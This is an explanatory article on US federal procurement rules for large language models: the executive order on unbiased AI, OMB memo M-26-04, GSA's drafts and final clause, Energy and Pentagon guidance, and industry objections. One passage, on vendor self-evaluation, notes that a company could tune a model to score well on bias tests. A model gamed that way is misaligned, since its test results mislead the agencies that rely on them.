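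An agency can request the methods and results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. Vought gives the example of testing with pairs of prompts on political topics, as Anthropic does with its models. The agency can also ask how a model scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones, sometimes in several languages. It may also want product features such as citations that show where an answer came from, or the ability to add its own standing instructions.

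Agencies often buy AI from a reseller that didn't develop the model. They can ask the reseller to disclose what it added, such as filters, a system prompt or further training, but what it can reveal about the original model depends on whether the developer cooperates. Vought told agencies to "consider these nuances" but didn't say what to do if the developer refuses. The agency must still obtain enough information to judge compliance, so under a strict reading it could not go ahead with the purchase.

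In M-26-04, OMB set no passing score that a contracting officer could use to decide whether, for example, GPT-5's 89% on Anthropic's test is good enough. Agencies may also use the disclosures to compare competing offers if the solicitation includes that as an evaluation factor, so the same score could help a vendor win at one agency and have no effect at another.

### Two purchases

Vought suggested in footnotes how requests might vary. Besides the tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, he mentioned public-facing LLMs, for which agencies may want additional documentation.

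Suppose a benefits agency wants a chatbot for its website. It must request the minimum documents. It would also have good reason to request the system prompt, because some visitors will ask whether a benefit is fair as well as how to claim it. It might ask which topics the filters block, how the model did on paired political prompts, and who wrote those prompts. If many visitors speak Spanish, it could ask for scores in Spanish. It might also insist on citations so that people can trace wrong answers about eligibility.

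The incident tool summarizes alerts and logs for analysts, so its likely failures are inventing a detail or missing an intrusion. A security team buying it would learn almost nothing from the vendor's results on gun-control prompts. The team still has to request the minimum documents, which the vendor may have to get from the model's developer because the LLM is probably part of a larger product. The team could also ask what keeps the summaries factual, how the model handles ambiguous inputs and whether each statement links to a log entry. M-26-04 requires none of this if the tool is part of a national security system.

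### Existing contracts and agency policies

The memo took effect immediately for new solicitations and orders. For existing contracts, agencies "should, to the extent practicable" add terms on the principles before using an option to extend the contract.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls this "a massive loophole" because most leading developers already had federal contracts. By December 2025, 43 agencies had signed up for the cheap AI deals GSA had negotiated, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). OpenAI's $1 deal ran until August 2026, and xAI's deal for Grok runs longer. Hickok is the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that joined the campaign against Grok, and wants agencies to review every existing contract now and suspend those whose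 models don't meet the requirements.

The gap in coverage of existing contracts began with the order, which also tells agencies to revise them only "to the extent practicable". OMB narrowed it slightly by adding a deadline tied to contract options. Under the memo's rule for new orders, an agency that starts buying through an old GSA contract should also have to include the terms in its order. Agencies that signed up before December 2025 could still wait until the option deadline, and a contract with no option to extend has no such deadline.

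Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procurement policies and give their staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. In January, the Interior Department's *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McInerny and Brandon, 2026) told contracting officers to apply M-26-04 to solicitations and contracts for LLMs. The Energy Department issued its acquisition letter on May 8, about two months after the deadline.

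The Pentagon's guidance is dated October 20, seven months late. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon official in charge of contracting policy, reminded buyers that compliance is mandatory. He also gave them templates for choosing which documents to request, instructing vendors and writing the contract. Buyers can adapt the templates to the risk of each purchase.

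M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB's director extends it. The executive order has no expiry date, so if the memo expired, agencies would still have to buy only compliant models, but they would no longer share a common list of documents to ask for.

### Who checks the vendor?

Hickok also objects that the memo relies on vendors to evaluate themselves. A company can choose tests that suit its model, or tune the model to do well on them, and then report the scores to a buyer that has no results of its own. Hickok notes that an April 2025 OMB memo requires independent evaluation when agencies acquire AI, and that M-26-04 does not mention this requirement. The requirement still applies, since Vought wrote the new memo to complement the April one and did not replace it. But he gave agencies no independent test for truth-seeking or neutrality, so a general duty to evaluate may not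 lead anyone to check for either.

The cards have a similar weakness, because OMB did not specify how detailed they must be. xAI released Grok 4 without a card. In the card it published later, xAI acknowledged political bias but, by Hickok's account, gave no meaningful detail about what it had done to reduce it, and the card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". OpenAI's card for GPT-5 described the training data only in broad terms, such as public information from the internet and material from partners. Hickok adds that M-26-04 does not explicitly require vendors to disclose the outside datasets and tools used to develop a model. Agencies could get some of that information by asking the optional question about training abroad. OMB does not require agencies to publish what they receive.

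Hickok's complaint about feedback is only partly right. Reports sent through the vendor's channel do go to the company with the most to lose from them, but agencies must also create a reporting process for their own staff. Members of the public who use an agency's chatbot have no equivalent way to report to the government.

Jose Arrieta, a former chief information officer of the Department of Health and Human Services, viewed the memo much more favorably. Arrieta told Federal News Network that it is "not about banning models at all" and gives procurement staff cover to ask vendors harder questions. But Arrieta wondered how an agency would audit a model without an explicit audit policy, and said someone would have to write templates and a guide to vetting vendors.

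OMB's best defense is that the order limited what it could require. Trump had told it to avoid being too prescriptive, to let vendors take different approaches and to protect sensitive technical data. A long mandatory form for every model card would have been hard to reconcile with those instructions.

The defense is weaker for self-evaluation. The order gives vendors latitude in how they comply, but an agency can still check whether they did. The Stanford and Dartmouth researchers and The Washington Post measured slant without model weights, and an agency could do the same before it signs a contract. McInerny and Brandon already tell Interior's evaluation teams to test AI products as far as feasible.

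A better argument for leaving the tests to vendors, though not one Vought made, is that if officials wrote the questions and graded the answers, an administration could define neutrality as agreement with itself. Many of the order's critics fear this. An outside body could run the tests, but the government would still have to choose that body and decide what score is acceptable.

In its letter, the Energy Department calls for independent testing, including paired prompts and checks for changes in a model's behavior over time. The attached contract clause requires vendors to run government-approved bias tests and verify every year that the model still complies. In other respects, the department asks for less than OMB does. Its policy applies only where AI is a "predominant function" of the purchase, while M-26-04 also covers LLMs built into other software. The department also excluded, for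 now, its management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of the national laboratories, because it had not worked out how to apply the principles to scientific research.

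## What do federal contracts now require of AI vendors?

Section 4(b) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, requires every LLM contract that an agency signs after OMB's guidance to include two terms. The first requires the model to comply with the Unbiased AI Principles. The second requires the vendor to pay the costs of decommissioning the model, or taking it out of service, if the agency terminates the contract over the vendor's noncompliance. Before terminating, the agency must give the vendor "a reasonable period to cure" the problem.

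The order does not specify how long that period should be or which costs count. Moving an agency's records out of the old system presumably counts, but retraining staff on a replacement might not. Agencies should add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable and where the contract allows.

The cost term matters more than the power to terminate. Federal agencies can already end most contracts "for convenience", without alleging fault, but they then pay the vendor for work done and cover the cost of switching. The order moves the switching cost to the vendor. If an agency has built a chatbot into its benefits system, that cost could exceed the vendor's profit on the sale.

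### Why "material" matters

M-26-04 does not mention decommissioning costs, but it adds an instruction for agencies to label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment". Vought's stated reason was to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a problem. Such a termination goes on the vendor's record and can hurt its later bids.

The label also matters under the False Claims Act, which the memo does not mention. Under that law, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. The falsehood must be material to payment, so a contract that calls a requirement material helps the person suing, although the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that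 such a label is relevant but not decisive. Courts also consider, for example, whether the government kept paying after it learned of similar violations.

If a vendor tells an agency that its model treated 95% of paired political prompts even-handedly when its own tests showed 70%, and then sends monthly invoices, an employee who knew about the tests could sue. A vendor that reported its results honestly faces much less legal risk if the model is later found to lean left, because the law punishes knowing or reckless falsehoods.

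The memo tells agencies to call certain requirements material. These appear to be the documentation requests rather than neutrality itself, so a false model card is a bigger legal risk than a slanted answer. Trump's January 2025 order on DEI among contractors was more direct, citing the False Claims Act by section number.

### GSA's two drafts

Many vendors will encounter these rules in GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of contracts with terms GSA has already negotiated. GSA's AI clause, 552.239-7001, deals mostly with data, such as who owns an agency's prompts and whether a vendor may train on them. The clause's first draft covered the order's principles in one paragraph near the end.

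GSA published that draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on March 6, 2026. It copied the order's two principles and gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as its example of dogma, but it left out the exception for judgments that a user prompts or can readily see. Read literally, the draft would have put a company in breach even if it openly published its model's values. It also required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to comply, without defining the phrase, and to carry out, as far as possible, any AI directives that OMB might issue during the contract.

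The March draft let the government test a model at any time, with its own benchmarks, for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. The government did not have to reveal the questions or the method. Some secrecy is reasonable because vendors that know the questions can train their models to pass. But they can't easily fix failed answers without knowing which ones failed, and the draft said only that the government "may" share results.

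Under the draft, if a model did not comply, the agency could suspend it until the vendor fixed the problem. If the agency terminated the contract for breach of the principles, the vendor owed "reasonable decommissioning costs" with no upper limit. The draft omitted the cure period that the order requires.

GSA published a second draft on June 17 and took comments until August 3. *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), the notice for the draft, said that a deviation from existing rules, a formal rulemaking or both might follow. The new draft no longer named DEI, but it set a stricter standard for compliance. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, with no mention of commercial efforts.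 GSA also listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

The June draft gave vendors more protection once a dispute began. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a vendor would owe decommissioning costs only if it failed to fix a problem after specific written notice, and the government would have to disclose enough for the vendor to understand the finding. Contracting officers would also have to cap those costs in advance, as a percentage of the contract's value.

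### The objections

Many of the more than 75 comments concerned vendors' control over the models. Many companies that sell AI to the government did not build the model they sell. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, said that such companies generally cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its own platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for them and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. It also argued that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule. Microsoft and Nvidia shared the concern about third-party and open models. Nvidia pointed out that the publisher of a free model may have no relationship with the government.

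The objection that some vendors don't control the models they sell is mostly right, since a reseller can't retrain someone else's model. But a company that writes the system prompt has some influence over the model's answers, as Stanford and Dartmouth researchers showed when they tested a neutrality instruction.

Other commenters objected to the standard itself. The Business Software Alliance (2026) asked GSA to require only "commercially reasonable efforts" and to replace its undisclosed tests with widely available ones. EPIC, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), EFF and Upturn, another digital rights group, called the principles technically infeasible and open to political misuse. They argued that an undefined requirement and a government-written test give officials wide discretion over who passes, and that a developer might change its model to suit whichever administration is in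 power.

*GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis of the March draft by the law firm Baker Botts, noted that some state laws push companies to test their AI for demographic bias, and that a federal official might treat that testing as prohibited ideology. A company could then face conflicting pressure from a state and a federal agency over the same testing. Dropping DEI from the text in June made this conflict less likely but did not rule it out, because "ideological dogma" was still undefined.

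### The final clause

GSA released the final text in late September as a class deviation, an approved departure from its procurement rules that it can use before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and had to include it in new contracts from October 19. They may also add it to existing contracts.

GSA's AI policy for new contracts omits most of the neutrality language, including the ban on encoding partisan or ideological judgments. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure their models to answer factual prompts and to prioritize "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Models must still acknowledge uncertainty. A model that leans left but gets its facts right would not clearly breach these requirements.

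However, GSA kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". The word "unsolicited" helps a little because it excludes content a user asks for, such as a speech, but "ideological content" is as vague as it was in March. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, worried that the phrase could become code for deciding that certain content is ideological "and therefore we won't work with you" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

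The final clause is harsher on suspension than either draft. It lets the government suspend a model "at any time" and no longer ties this power to a performance problem. This matters more under GSA's newest deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, which both moved to charging agencies by use in autumn 2026. Anthropic's deal also has no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A vendor paid by use earns nothing from a suspended model, and the agency can suspend it without proving a breach.

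GSA's final clause makes termination less risky for vendors by capping their liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. If an agency terminated a $4 million chatbot order for cause and spent $1.5 million taking the chatbot out of service, the vendor would owe at most $1 million and the agency would pay the other $500,000. Under the March draft, the vendor would have owed the full $1.5 million, as long as the costs were reasonable. Under the June draft, the contracting officer would have set the cap, and a cap of 10% on a $4 million contract would have limited the vendor's bill to $400,000.

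The vendor must also report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias in the model's output or makes it less truthful. A developer that updates its model every few weeks can meet that duty reliably only if it tests for bias each time. Vendors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request. The clause no longer lists those principles, so vendors must look them up in the order, which does name DEI.

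A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and was using the feedback to clarify obligations and make the clause more commercially workable. The text supports much of that account. Software companies got a less demanding effort standard, but not the public tests they wanted. GSA also limited the clause to government purchases of AI, and among subcontractors, its duties now apply only to those that handle government data. The main contractor is still responsible for compliance with the clause, however, and must now use "best efforts" to vet those subcontractors, whereas the June draft required only "due diligence".

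Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, responded to the retreat from the principles with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is". Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT was also relieved, but told Will that an official could still try "to force the hand of a vendor".

The retreat creates a legal problem for GSA, though, because the executive order requires contract terms under which the model must "comply with" the principles, and a promise of reasonable efforts toward accuracy falls well short of that. M-26-04 calls more loosely for terms "addressing compliance", which the requests for documents arguably satisfy. An agency that buys through GSA and wants to be safe could add its own neutrality term when it places an order.

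### The Energy Department and the Pentagon

The Energy Department's May acquisition letter requires contracting officers to insert its clause in all the contracts the letter covers. The clause also applies to subcontractors at every level. Under the clause, an AI model's default answers must not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective.

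The ban on putting a viewpoint at a disadvantage is broader than the order, which forbids only manipulating answers in favor of dogma. Read literally, the ban covers an accurate statement that vaccines don't cause autism. The department can't have meant to ban such answers, since the same clause requires accuracy, but it did not say which requirement takes priority.

The Energy Department's clause also goes further than M-26-04 by making compliance with the principles, as well as the paperwork, material to payment. If the department finds a material failure, it may send a written notice and set a cure period in which the vendor must fix the problem at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the product, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations or terminate the contract. The clause omits the order's term on decommissioning costs.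 GSA's final clause includes that term but, unlike Energy's, imposes no duty of neutrality.

The Pentagon's October templates leave the wording flexible. Harper reported that buyers can put the suggested contract language in the statement of work, the part of a contract that describes the job. A company that sells the same chatbot to the Army and the Navy could therefore have different neutrality terms in each contract.

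| Document | Wording on neutrality | Names DEI? | Exception for prompted or disclosed judgments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order, July 2025 | No manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | Yes | Yes |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | The same, without the example | No | Yes |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Nearly the same as the order | Yes | No |
| Energy clause, May 2026 | Default answers must not favor or disfavor any party, ideology or viewpoint | No | Only for perspectives the user requests |
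| GSA draft, June 2026 | No manipulating answers in favor of "ideological dogma" | No | None in the law firms' summaries |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | No duty of neutrality, but tests for "unsolicited ideological content" | No | None |

These contract terms weaken the disclosure exception, the order's main concession to developers. The Energy letter repeats the exception in full among its definitions, but the clause that vendors sign keeps only the half about user requests. Energy's vendors must still disclose system prompts if asked, but disclosure doesn't excuse a slant.

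### Enforcement so far

GSA changes its schedule contracts in batches called refreshes. It first proposed the AI clause with Refresh 31 and then deferred it to Refresh 32, but the advance notice for Refresh 32 did not list it, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. In October, the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reported that GSA intended to include the clause in Refresh 34, scheduled for November 6. As of early December, there was no public confirmation that it had done so.

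There also appears to be no publicly known case of an agency terminating a vendor under the principles. That isn't surprising, since Energy's clause was about seven months old by then and GSA's less than two, and the order requires a cure period before a vendor has to pay. Agencies can also let a contract lapse or use a product less without giving a reason, so a vendor might lose business over its model's politics without anyone outside the agency knowing.

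In February 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces this to the Pentagon's demand to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under procurement-security laws, not under Executive Order 14319, whose principles concern what a model says rather than how the government uses it.

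GSA's March draft, released about a week after Trump's instruction, put the two subjects together. Outside the paragraph on the principles, it would have given the government a license to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing work because of a vendor's own policies. CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026) objected that safety training restricts many lawful uses, in a comment quoted by ARI, an AI policy group. GSA removed both provisions in June.

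On October 27, GSA announced an expanded agreement that gives agencies a 40% discount on Claude, even though Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court. OpenAI had reached a new deal in September. Both companies' models had leaned left in The Washington Post's June test, but GSA evidently did not treat that as a reason to stop buying them.
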